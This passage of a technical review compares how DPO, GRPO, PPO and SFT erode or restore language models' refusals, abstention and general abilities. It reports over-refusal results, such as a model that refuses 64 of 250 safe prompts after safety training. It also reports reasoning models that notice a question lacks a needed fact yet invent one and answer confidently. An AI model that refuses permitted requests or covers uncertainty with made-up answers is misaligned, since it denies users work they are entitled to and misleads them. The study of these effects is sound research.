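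Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores, about 18 pairs, raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also raised them, but keeping more than that lowered them again. Most of the low-scoring pairs had one refusal and one compliant answer. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two compliant answers, lowered refusal rates about as much as training on the full dataset.

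A simpler rule, dropping every pair in which both answers are of the same kind, might therefore work about as well. This rule made DPO much safer in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

The drawback of this filtering is that it discards most of the data. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that near-identical pairs still contain useful information. Their method makes small random changes to the model's weights and checks which ones make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. It then moves the weights in a direction that combines the successful changes. They report better length-controlled win rates, which don't measure refusals.

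### An SFT term and clearer pairs

A common remedy is to add an SFT term to the DPO loss, so that the model also learns to imitate the chosen answer. Razin and colleagues compared this with filtering and with "gold" pairs, each containing one refusal and one compliant answer. The gold pairs came from various models and had human labels. The numbers are the average change in the chosen answer's log-probability.

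| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

With filtering, the chosen answers still lost a lot of probability, yet the models refused more often. A model can decline a request in thousands of ways, and most of the lost probability must have gone to other refusals. A developer who tracks only the chosen answer's probability could therefore wrongly conclude that the model is refusing less, so refusal rates have to be measured directly.

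The gold runs aren't perfectly comparable with the others because they used a fifth of the learning rate. For each dataset, the team chose the highest rate at which training stayed stable. The filtered runs used the same rate as the original DPO runs, so a lower learning rate can't explain why filtering worked.

Changing the DPO loss seems to help only partly. The 2026 paper *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* proposes a loss called SquaredDPO. Chosen answers still lose probability with this loss, but less than with DPO.

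### Freshly sampled pairs

Training on the model's own answers is another possible remedy. Answers from other models can be ones the policy would almost never write. If such an answer is the rejected one, lowering its probability further mostly raises the probability of whatever output is already most likely. Researchers call this the squeezing effect. In *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), DPO training of a 410-million-parameter model lowered the log-probability of chosen answers by 11.90 and of rejected answers by 26.35, while raising that of the most likely output by 5.85. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that the effect is weaker when the rejected answer is one the policy might give.

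However, the pairs in the refusal experiment came from the model being trained, and its refusals still collapsed. The model wrote all the pairs before training began, so offline DPO's coverage problem remained. For most prompts, the pairs never included the compliant answers that were becoming more likely. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that DPO gets no preference signal about such answers.

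Sampling new pairs during training should counter this. Once the model starts to comply, some new pairs will include compliant answers, which the judge will mark as worse than any refusal. This fits Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that online DPO barely lowered the probability of chosen answers, though they did not measure refusals. Pairs still need to be chosen carefully, because a model that nearly always refuses will keep producing pairs of two refusals.

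### What an SFT term did not protect

An SFT term can keep the chosen answers likely while the model gets worse at something else. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on questions about company filings, using DPO with an SFT term. The DPO part used the average log-probability per token (length normalisation) so that long answers did not count for more. Yuan tested the model on three tasks with 160 questions each, across eight random seeds.

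The study used equivalence tests, which require evidence that any change is small. An ordinary test may find no significant drop because it has too little data to detect one. Yuan set the limit at 5 points in either direction and fixed the plan before running six of the eight seeds. A task passed only if both of its 90% confidence intervals, one calculated across seeds and the other across questions, lay entirely within that limit. The table gives the intervals across questions.

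| Task | Before | After | Change | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts from a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.6 | −1.8 to +0.9 | Equivalent |
| Writing a tool call in JSON, a data format | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.5 | −5.3 to −2.0 | Equivalence not shown |
| Sorting a question into one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.2 | −34.9 to −25.5 | Clear loss |

In the sorting task, the model often invented category names that looked like the real ones. This error peaked partway through training, at 19.6% of answers, and then fell to 10.6%. The share of answers with a valid but wrong category kept rising, to 25.8%. Most of the preference pairs favoured long analytical answers and none covered sorting. This may explain why performance fell most on the task with the shortest answers, but three tasks are too few to establish it.

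The chosen answers' probability hardly changed overall. In the compressed number format used for training, their log-probability per token ended 0.05 higher than it started. Yuan also loaded the trained changes onto the uncompressed model, where the log-probability temporarily dropped by 0.17, making each token about 16% less likely, and ended 0.03 lower than it started. Nearly all of the growing gap between chosen and rejected answers came from the rejected answers becoming less likely.

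The correct answers to the test questions were less stable. On the uncompressed model, their log-probability per token fell by 0.15 for extraction, 1.04 for tool calls and 1.47 for sorting. The SFT term thus kept the probability from falling only for the answers it trained the model to imitate. Yuan didn't train a version without the term, so the study can't show whether the term reduced the damage or contributed to it. The study also included no refusals.

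### When displacement is harmless

Displacement does no harm if the probability goes to equally good answers. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the lost probability went to other spellings, such as "yes". They think displacement is often benign in general instruction training too, since DPO has improved many models there. A small fall may even help. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and Locatelli (2024) found that models that gave the chosen answers slightly lower probability tended to produce more varied output and do better on new prompts. They suggest watching the model's most likely next tokens, because performance may be about to drop if those tokens' combined probability shrinks or becomes concentrated on fewer of them.

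Safety training can also succeed despite displacement. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained eight base models on example answers and then used DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset from which Janiak and colleagues took their safety pairs. DPO made the models much less likely to comply with harmful requests, even though the chosen answers became less likely in the one model for which they report this. The models had no earlier safety training, so DPO had few existing refusals to reduce. After DPO, the models also refused more harmless requests and gave lower-quality answers.

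The paper's own method, Suan, penalises each answer's drift from the reference model separately. It kept most of DPO's safety gain with fewer false refusals. But Suan was tuned, while DPO was run with its published default settings, which probably exaggerates the difference.

### Displacement in PPO and GRPO

GRPO can suffer a milder form of displacement, even though it trains on fresh answers. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, applied a single GRPO update to one maths question at a time, restarting from the same model each time. For some questions, the correct answers gained almost no probability or lost some. This happened mostly when the wrong answers were nearly right, because GRPO also penalised the correct steps they shared with the correct answers.

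The effect mostly slowed learning rather than reversing it. GRPO still raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on five maths tests from 19.1% to 41.1%. Removing all penalties on wrong answers gave 39.8%, while reducing them only on the most damaging tokens gave 41.9%.

The consequences can be worse when a model uses tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models to answer questions with a search engine. The probability of correct answers fell even while the reward was rising, and training collapsed after about 120 updates. By then, many wrong answers began with a good search, and GRPO penalised that search along with the rest of the answer. They note that PPO has been comparatively stable on such tasks.

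For refusals, PPO and GRPO have some protection that offline DPO lacks. If the reward depends only on whether the model refused, two refusals earn the same reward, so GRPO doesn't push them apart. DPO needs one response in each pair to be marked as preferred, even when both are refusals. A reward model that scores two refusals slightly differently would weaken this protection, especially in GRPO, which can magnify trivial differences in score. But PPO and GRPO keep sampling from the policy during training, so if it began to comply, its compliant answers would soon receive low scores. This reasoning is based on how the methods work, as Razin and colleagues tested only DPO and its variant IPO, which had the same problem.

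## Refusals lost while training for something else

Razin and colleagues' preference pairs were about refusal, but most fine-tuning has another purpose, such as more helpful answers or better arithmetic. The model already refuses harmful requests because of earlier training. Refusal erosion is the drop in the share of harmful requests refused between the start and end of a training stage. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests before the stage and 60% after it, the erosion is 30 percentage points. The final rate alone would not show whether training removed refusals or the model had few to begin with.

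### Models that looked the same after SFT

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, measured erosion under both DPO and GRPO. They started from an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, trained on about 49 billion tokens. They made six copies, or branches, and trained each on another 500 million tokens from a different source: general web text, web text with a different filter, mathematical web text, synthetic educational text, writing about how AI models should behave, and safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and criticism of those drafts. Every branch then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which taught refusal.

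After SFT, the web-text branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text branch 88.2%. Their scores on instruction following and general ability were about as close, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer either. Lu and colleagues then gave both the same DPO training on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, which reward general helpfulness. The table shows how far refusal rates fell, in percentage points, averaged over three seeds.

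| Harmful requests | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The web-text branch ended up refusing about 57% of the requests and the safety-text branch about 64%. The refusal rate fell more, by 37.8 points, in a copy that went straight to SFT without the extra 500 million tokens.

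The safety text protected refusals only if it came last. Two further branches were trained on both safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. The branch trained on the safety text last lost about 21 points on average, and the one trained on it first lost about 36. Mathematical text and filtered web text gave no protection, while synthetic educational text gave some. The writing about how models should behave contained more refusal phrases than the safety text but did not protect refusals consistently, so memorised phrases are unlikely to explain the protection.

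These large losses may be typical only of models very early in pretraining. The finished OLMo-2-1B was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, roughly 80 times as many as the early checkpoint. When Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the finished model, the web-text branch still refused 85% of harmful requests after DPO, so its refusal rate can't have fallen by more than 15 points. The safety text made almost no difference, perhaps because 500 million tokens were such a small share of the model's training.

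### GRPO on arithmetic

Lu and colleagues also used GRPO to train the two early branches to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 1,000, with a checker marking the answers. Both branches went from almost no correct answers to about 59%. Neither the training questions nor the reward involved safety, yet both branches lost refusals. Both also lost refusals when trained on Countdown, the number puzzle, where they reached 40% accuracy.

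| Training | Refusals lost, web text last | Refusals lost, safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| GRPO on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| GRPO on Countdown | 18.2 | 10.5 |

These results do not show whether DPO or GRPO preserves refusals better. In the web-text branch, the model lost about half as many refusals under GRPO as under DPO on UltraFeedback, but about twice as many as under DPO on Chatbot Arena. The GRPO and DPO runs differed in their prompts, their source of reward and the amount of training. Their progress also can't be compared, because there is no way to equate a gain in arithmetic accuracy with a gain in helpfulness.

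Even the gap between the two DPO runs may come mostly from the number of updates rather than from what the preferences favoured. The Chatbot Arena run made about 160 updates and the UltraFeedback run 469. If the Chatbot Arena run had kept losing refusals at the same rate for 469 updates, it would have lost about 27 points, most of the 32.2 that the UltraFeedback run lost. Ivison and colleagues saw the opposite order. Of these two datasets, only Chatbot Arena made their DPO model less safe.

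A fair comparison would train with DPO, offline and online, on right and wrong answers to the same greatest-common-divisor problems, and stop each run at the same accuracy. Lu and colleagues did not need these runs because they were studying how the last pre-training text affects later losses.

### More refusals, but hardly less harm

The safety-text branch also kept more of its refusals of harmless requests. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, whose prompts are safe or borderline, its refusal rate fell 13.5 points less than the web-text branch's. On OR-Bench's toxic prompts, the difference was 11.3 points. The safety text therefore seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse rather than an ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It also lowered the average score on four multiple-choice tests by 0.9 points.

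The extra over-refusal doesn't always occur. With a lower DPO learning rate, the two branches refused 51.4% and 50.4% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, and the safety-text branch still lost fewer refusals of harmful requests. On Pythia-1B, another small open model, the safety text cut that loss from 25.3 to 10.5 points, and over-refusal was almost identical in the two branches.

Lu and colleagues counted refusals by searching the start of each answer for phrases such as "I cannot". WildGuard, a classifier that uses the meaning of an answer, gave the same result for 97–99% of answers. But its harmfulness ratings showed at most a weak difference between the branches, possibly because the models were not capable enough to give much harmful help. They scored about 25% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. The same loss of refusals could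 do more harm in a more capable model.

### Six objectives on harmless data

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO with five other ways of training on harmless tasks. The tasks were grade-school maths, engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity questions. Most of the results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All runs used LoRA at rank 16 and the same learning rate, and each stopped after a fixed number of training tokens. To measure safety, the researchers took harmful requests from StrongREJECT, reworded them to get past refusals, and counted how often the model gave harmful help.

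Besides DPO, they tested SFT, ORPO, SFT with a KL penalty, and two methods that change the prompts. Conditional fine-tuning tags examples as safe or unsafe. In inoculation prompting, some training prompts include an instruction to behave badly, so that the model associates bad behaviour with that instruction and not with ordinary requests.

With 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens, the methods were about equally safe and differed mainly in how well the model did the task. From 200,000 tokens, Vennemeyer and colleagues report that safety fell fastest in the models trained with SFT and DPO as their maths improved. At 800,000 tokens of maths, ORPO's harmful response rate was 0.6 points lower than inoculation prompting's (8.7% against 9.3%), but its accuracy was 13.5 points lower (60.0% against 73.5%).

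The averages over all training budgets do not fit this account well. The figures are harmful response rates.

| Objective | Grade-school maths | Range on the other three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5% | 11.9–12.4% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9–12.3% |
| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5–11.9% |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 11.5% | 11.0–12.0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% | 11.2–12.4% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5% | 10.8–12.3% |

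SFT has the second-lowest average on maths, but its average should be one of the highest if all six methods were equally safe at small budgets and SFT was among the worst at large ones. On the other three tasks, the differences are smaller than the uncertainty in each figure, which is about 1.8 points. The case for ORPO on maths is reasonable, but the broader claim that the objective becomes the main influence on safety needs stronger evidence.

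The DPO and ORPO data also included some unsafe answers marked as rejected, so these two methods received safety training that SFT did not. This could explain ORPO's low rate. DPO had the same advantage but did no better than SFT, perhaps because it lacks ORPO's imitation term. An imitation term prevented the loss of refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiments. The comparison included neither PPO nor GRPO.

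### When verifiable rewards left refusals mostly intact

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that the harmful response rate fell by an average of 3.2 points after training with verifiable rewards, whereas Lu and colleagues' GRPO runs eroded refusals. Cho, Song and colleagues tested six Qwen2.5 models that they or others had trained this way, five with GRPO and one with REINFORCE++, a related method. Each model and its starting point answered 1,418 harmful requests. In two models trained with SFT on worked reasoning, the harmful response rate rose by an average of about 25 points.

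The results for individual models are less uniform. The table combines the study's five sets of requests, weighting each set by its size.

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO, maths | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO, maths | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | REINFORCE++, maths | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
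| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, maths | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GRPO, maths | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The average fell only because of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which complied with most harmful requests before training and so had few refusals to lose. The other four models became slightly less safe. The 32-billion-parameter model's rise of 4 points is more than three times its standard error, so the choice of requests probably doesn't explain it. GRPO preserved most, but not all, refusals in the models that had them. SFT did far more damage to the same 32-billion-parameter model, but the SFT runs also used different data.

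Cho and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. As in RLHF, the best policy for a verifiable reward multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a weight w, which is larger for correct answers. If s is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, the share of safe answers changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

where the covariance and the average weight come from the starting model. If safe and unsafe answers are equally likely to be correct, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. Suppose instead that half the answers to a prompt are safe, that 20% of the safe ones and 60% of the unsafe ones are correct, and that a correct answer has three times the weight of a wrong one. The average weight is then 1.8 and the covariance −0.2, so the share of safe answers falls from 50% to 39%.

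The formula treats each prompt separately. A harmful request that never appears in training earns no reward, so the ideal policy would respond to it exactly as before. Real models use the same weights for every prompt, so training on maths problems can change how they respond to harmful requests. Lu and colleagues' arithmetic reward was unrelated to safety, but refusal still fell by about 17 points in their web-text branch. The theory explains why a checker doesn't directly train the model to stop refusing, but it doesn't rule out side effects.

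*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence that such side effects can be small. The researchers trained four Llama and Qwen instruct models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, then tested each model on the tasks it had not trained on, plus MATH and two safety datasets. GRPO improved the target task with no noticeable average loss elsewhere. SFT caused clear losses, even when the model imitated its own correct answers from before training. The safety datasets were two of the five tests in each average, so a 10-point drop on one would have lowered the average by just 2 points.

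GRPO on Countdown badly eroded refusals in Lu and colleagues' models but caused no noticeable general loss in Chen and colleagues'. The difference in starting models is a plausible reason. Chen and colleagues used Llama and Qwen models, which Meta and Alibaba had trained on far more text and post-trained much more extensively than Lu and colleagues' early checkpoint. Differences in GRPO's settings could also have contributed.

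### Questions that have no answer

Training with a checker reduces refusals more consistently when the question has no answer. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* found large drops in these refusals in all four models it trained, three Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training used PPO on about 40,000 competition maths problems, and every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

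Here the reward itself discourages refusing. Every ordinary training problem has an answer, so "I don't know" always earns zero. A wrong guess also earns zero, but a right one earns more, so guessing never scores lower than refusing. This would apply to GRPO as well. If two of eight answers are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know", the "I don't know" gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as a wrong answer. If the same checker labelled pairs for DPO, "I don't know" would be among the rejected answers.

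As a remedy, *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* made some of the training problems unanswerable. A language model rewrote them by removing a necessary fact, making a condition vague or adding a contradiction. For these problems, only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table compares ordinary training with training in which 10% of the problems were unanswerable.

| Model | Declined, unanswerable maths | Declined, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
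|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |

Accuracy fell less on easier tests. On MATH500, the three Qwen models' scores did not change, and Llama's fell by 3 points. Making 1% of the training problems unanswerable had little effect, while making 50% unanswerable cut Qwen2.5-7B's average maths accuracy from about 55% to 45%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to decline only when 30% of the problems were unanswerable.

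The models had trained only on maths, so their gains on factual questions are impressive. But the answerable test questions were all maths, so *The Hallucination Tax* didn't measure whether a model that declines 99% of unanswerable factual questions also declines many that it could answer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of questions. It draws on 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others lack a necessary detail, such as one that asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. Abstention here includes pointing out the missing fact or expressing doubt, as well as saying "I don't know".

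They also tested the checkpoints that Tülu 3's developers released after each training stage. On most kinds of question, abstention improved through SFT and then DPO but got worse after PPO with verifiable rewards. The exception was questions with missing details, where abstention had already dropped sharply during SFT. This pattern doesn't show that DPO preserves abstention better than PPO, because the two stages also used different training signals. Human or AI raters can prefer an honest "I don't know" to a made-up answer, but a checker for solvable problems never rewards it.

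Kirichenko and colleagues also report that reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. They compared two reasoning models, s1.1 and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, with the instruct models they were built from. Both reasoning models learned to reason through SFT on another model's worked solutions, so the 24% doesn't measure the effect of PPO or GRPO. It suggests that imitating confident solutions can also discourage abstention.

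The reasoning models often detected the problem. Their reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers, but they often invented the missing fact and answered anyway. Giving s1.1 more room to reason improved its accuracy but not its abstention, which got worse on one dataset. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models can internally detect an unsolvable problem without indicating this. If the ability is still there, it should be easier to restore than one that training has erased. This may be why a small share of unanswerable problems works so well, and why Kirichenko and colleagues could improve abstention just by describing in the system prompt when to abstain.

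### Does the loss depend on how far the model moves?

When the reward doesn't directly cause a loss, the model may have moved too far from its starting point. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose in *RL's Razor* that the KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets, whichever method trained it. They average this divergence over the starting model's answers, not the trained model's.

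Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use with many different settings of SFT and GRPO. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, GRPO reduced the model's performance on six general benchmarks much less than SFT did. Across the language-model runs, a curve based only on KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image-recognition experiment, where they could run many more variations, it explained 96%. The size of the change in the weights explained at most 58%.

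Training on answers the model generates during training tends to keep this distance small. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the model starts by giving A 60% of the time, B 10% and a wrong answer 30%. GRPO can reach 99% accuracy by making both correct answers more likely in proportion, to about 85% and 14%. If the SFT data always contains B, SFT might reach the same accuracy with B at 98% and A at 1%. The KL divergence from the starting model is 0.78 in the first case and 3.25 in the second.

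Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea by using SFT to train a model on the labels that solved the image task while changing the model as little as possible. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The result is good evidence that reinforcement learning preserves abilities because it changes the model less, and that SFT can do the same with suitable data. Chen and colleagues reached a compatible result with language models. SFT caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, while removing GRPO's KL penalty usually made little difference.

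Neither group tested DPO. The closest method in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments was SimPO, which trained the model offline on correct answers from the SFT data and wrong answers from another model. SimPO changed the model about as much as SFT did and caused about as much forgetting. Training only on correct answers newly generated by the model gave results like GRPO's, so using fresh answers mattered more than learning from wrong ones. Offline DPO on other models' answers would probably resemble SimPO, but its reference model and learning rate could change the result. In Nikolich and colleagues' experiment, DPO with a low learning rate changed the model very little and preserved its maths ability.

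By the same reasoning, online DPO should forget roughly as little as GRPO does, but training on fresh answers doesn't guarantee this. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model on chat with online DPO, it became much worse at maths. A right-or-wrong reward can't increase once an answer is correct, but their reward model could always give a slightly higher score, so training could keep pushing the policy to change. The KL coefficient was also low, so the penalty for changing was weak.

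Shenfeld and colleagues' six benchmarks did not include refusals of harmful requests. Models that move the same distance from their starting points can lose different numbers of refusals. In Lu and colleagues' DPO runs, the weights of the web-text and safety-text branches changed by almost exactly the same amount. An approximate KL measure was 10% lower for the safety-text branch, but that branch lost 25% fewer refusals. Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods from a single starting model, so this doesn't contradict their results, but a KL limit that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

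Earlier safety training can also change how much safety a model loses at a given KL divergence. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained Mistral and Qwen models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, using different strengths of a method meant to make the safety training last. The researchers then ran SFT on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and tracked a safety reward as the KL divergence grew. At the best strength, the safety reward stayed closer to level in both models. Developers can therefore watch KL divergence for early signs of trouble, but they still have to test refusals directly.

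## Teaching reasoning models to refuse with DPO and with GRPO

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Learning to do this often weakens their refusals, so developers may have to teach them to refuse again. This extra training can make them reason less well, a loss that Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named in *Safety Tax*. They started from s1.1-32B, which had learned to reason through SFT, and trained it with SFT for five more passes over 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Each refusal came after the same short thought in the DirectRefusal dataset and after a long chain of reasoning in SafeChain.

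| Model | Harmful responses | Average on three reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning to reason | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model then reasoned worse than it had before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by only 7 points but left the model answering nearly a third of the harmful requests. The loss in reasoning therefore depended heavily on the form of the refusals. All these runs used SFT, so they don't show how much DPO or GRPO would reduce reasoning.

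In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) define the safety tax as the drop in a model's average reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score rises. A model that starts refusing harmless requests can therefore have a safety tax of zero if it still solves maths problems as well as before, so over-refusal must be measured separately.

### DPO and GRPO on Qwen3-8B

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, compared DPO and GRPO on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model that already refused most harmful requests. One classifier measured how often the model gave harmful answers to each of three sets of harmful requests, and another measured how often it refused XSTest's 250 safe prompts. The "safety error" in the table is the plain average of these four rates. The reasoning score is the average over four maths and science tests.

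| Training | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Over-refusal | Safety error | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 4.5 | 38.4 | 0.4 | 19.6 | 76.1 |
| DPO | 31.9 | 2.9 | 34.9 | 2.0 | 17.9 | 78.9 |
| GRPO | 27.7 | 2.2 | 30.1 | 2.0 | 15.5 | 78.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 23.2 | 1.9 | 23.2 | 1.6 | 12.5 | 78.7 |

GRPO reduced harmful responses more than DPO did, with the same over-refusal rate and slightly worse reasoning performance. Neither method made a large difference. Averaged over the three sets of harmful requests, the harmful response rate fell from 26.0% to 23.2% with DPO and to 20.0% with GRPO. Adding an SFT stage before GRPO lowered it to 16.1%.

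The safety error counts both harmful responses and over-refusals, so it can be a poor guide to either. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model on DirectRefusal, it gave fewer harmful responses than the GRPO model on all three sets. But it also refused 37.6% of the safe prompts, so its safety error was 23.0, worse than before training.

The improvement in reasoning is probably not a benefit of safety training. Most of it came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, on which every method in the paper, even DirectRefusal, raised the score by 7 to 11 points. The untrained model may have scored low because of something other than its reasoning ability, such as how it presented its answers.

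Chen and colleagues are promoting their own method, Beacon, so they had little reason to get the best results from DPO or GRPO. They don't describe how they built DPO's preference pairs, and they report no repeated training runs. For GRPO they set the KL coefficient to 1.0, compared with 0.04 in DeepSeek's first runs, which may have kept the model too close to its starting point. GRPO's lead over DPO is therefore only weak evidence that its update rule is better.

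Some of the AIME scores also look odd. With eight answers to each of the 30 problems, every score should be a multiple of about 0.42 points. The scores for DPO and plain GRPO fit this pattern, but those for SFT followed by GRPO, and for Beacon on all four of the paper's main models, don't. Chen and colleagues may have averaged several runs in some cases, but they don't say so.

### The starting model changes the result

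Chen and colleagues ran GRPO, but not DPO, on three more models. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models are smaller models trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers. In this table, the harmful response rate is the average over the three sets of requests.

| Starting model | Harmful responses | Over-refusal | Safety error | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8 → 33.0 | 0.8 → 0.8 | 22.6 → 24.9 | 74.5 → 75.7 |
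| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 → 20.0 | 0.4 → 2.0 | 19.6 → 15.5 | 76.1 → 78.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.9 → 30.8 | 1.2 → 6.4 | 43.7 → 24.7 | 69.2 → 67.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.0 → 13.0 | 0.4 → 25.6 | 39.1 → 16.1 | 67.7 → 63.3 |

GRPO reduced harmful responses much more in the two distilled models, which had more of them to begin with. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B went from refusing one of the 250 safe prompts to refusing 64, and its reasoning score fell by over 4 points. Its final safety error is close to that of Qwen3-8B, which still answers a fifth of harmful requests but rarely refuses a safe one.

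The rise in Qwen3-4B's safety error comes entirely from StrongREJECT, where harmful responses increased from 8.3% to 31.95%, while they fell on the other two sets. A misplaced decimal point could explain the increase, since 3.195% would be 10 of the 313 prompts and would fit the other results. The increase could also be real, since SafeChain training raised the same model's rate to 41.2%. Either way, the result is too isolated to show that GRPO makes small Qwen models less safe.

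### When GRPO has nothing to compare

GRPO learns by comparing answers within a group, so it needs some answers to be safer than others. Suppose the model answers a given prompt safely with probability p. In a group of G independent answers, all are safe with probability p^G and all are unsafe with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

$$P_{\text{mix}}=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

| Chance of a safe answer | Mixed groups, 8 answers | Mixed groups, 32 answers |
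|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | More than 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | More than 0.99 |

If the reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, advantage collapse occurs in every group whose answers are all safe or all unsafe. The formula is symmetrical, so a model that answers safely 95% of the time produces mixed groups only 34% of the time, the same as a model that does so 5% of the time. This does little harm at 95%, because the model already does what the developer wants, but at 5% the model needs training most and learns nothing from two groups in three.

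A model's average refusal rate can hide the problem because p differs from prompt to prompt. A model that refuses 80% of harmful requests might always refuse the same four out of five and always answer the fifth, in which case no group would contain both refusals and answers. In Chen and colleagues' trial runs, half the groups contained only unsafe answers.

A reward model with graded scores rarely produces exact ties, but it can push the policy in the wrong direction. If seven unsafe answers score 0.10 and an eighth, equally dangerous answer scores 0.12, GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65, however small the gap is. Training then makes a harmful answer more likely.

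Offline DPO can avoid advantage collapse because a developer can pair an unsafe answer with a safe one from another source, even for a request the model never refuses. Pairs drawn only from the model's own answers lack this benefit because those answers may all be unsafe.

Chen and colleagues also describe "unsafe diversification", in which a model's harmful answers become more varied during training. Their version of GRPO includes an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more answers. When all the advantages are zero, only this bonus and the KL penalty remain. If every answer within reach is unsafe, the best policy is proportional to

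$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}+\lambda_H}$$

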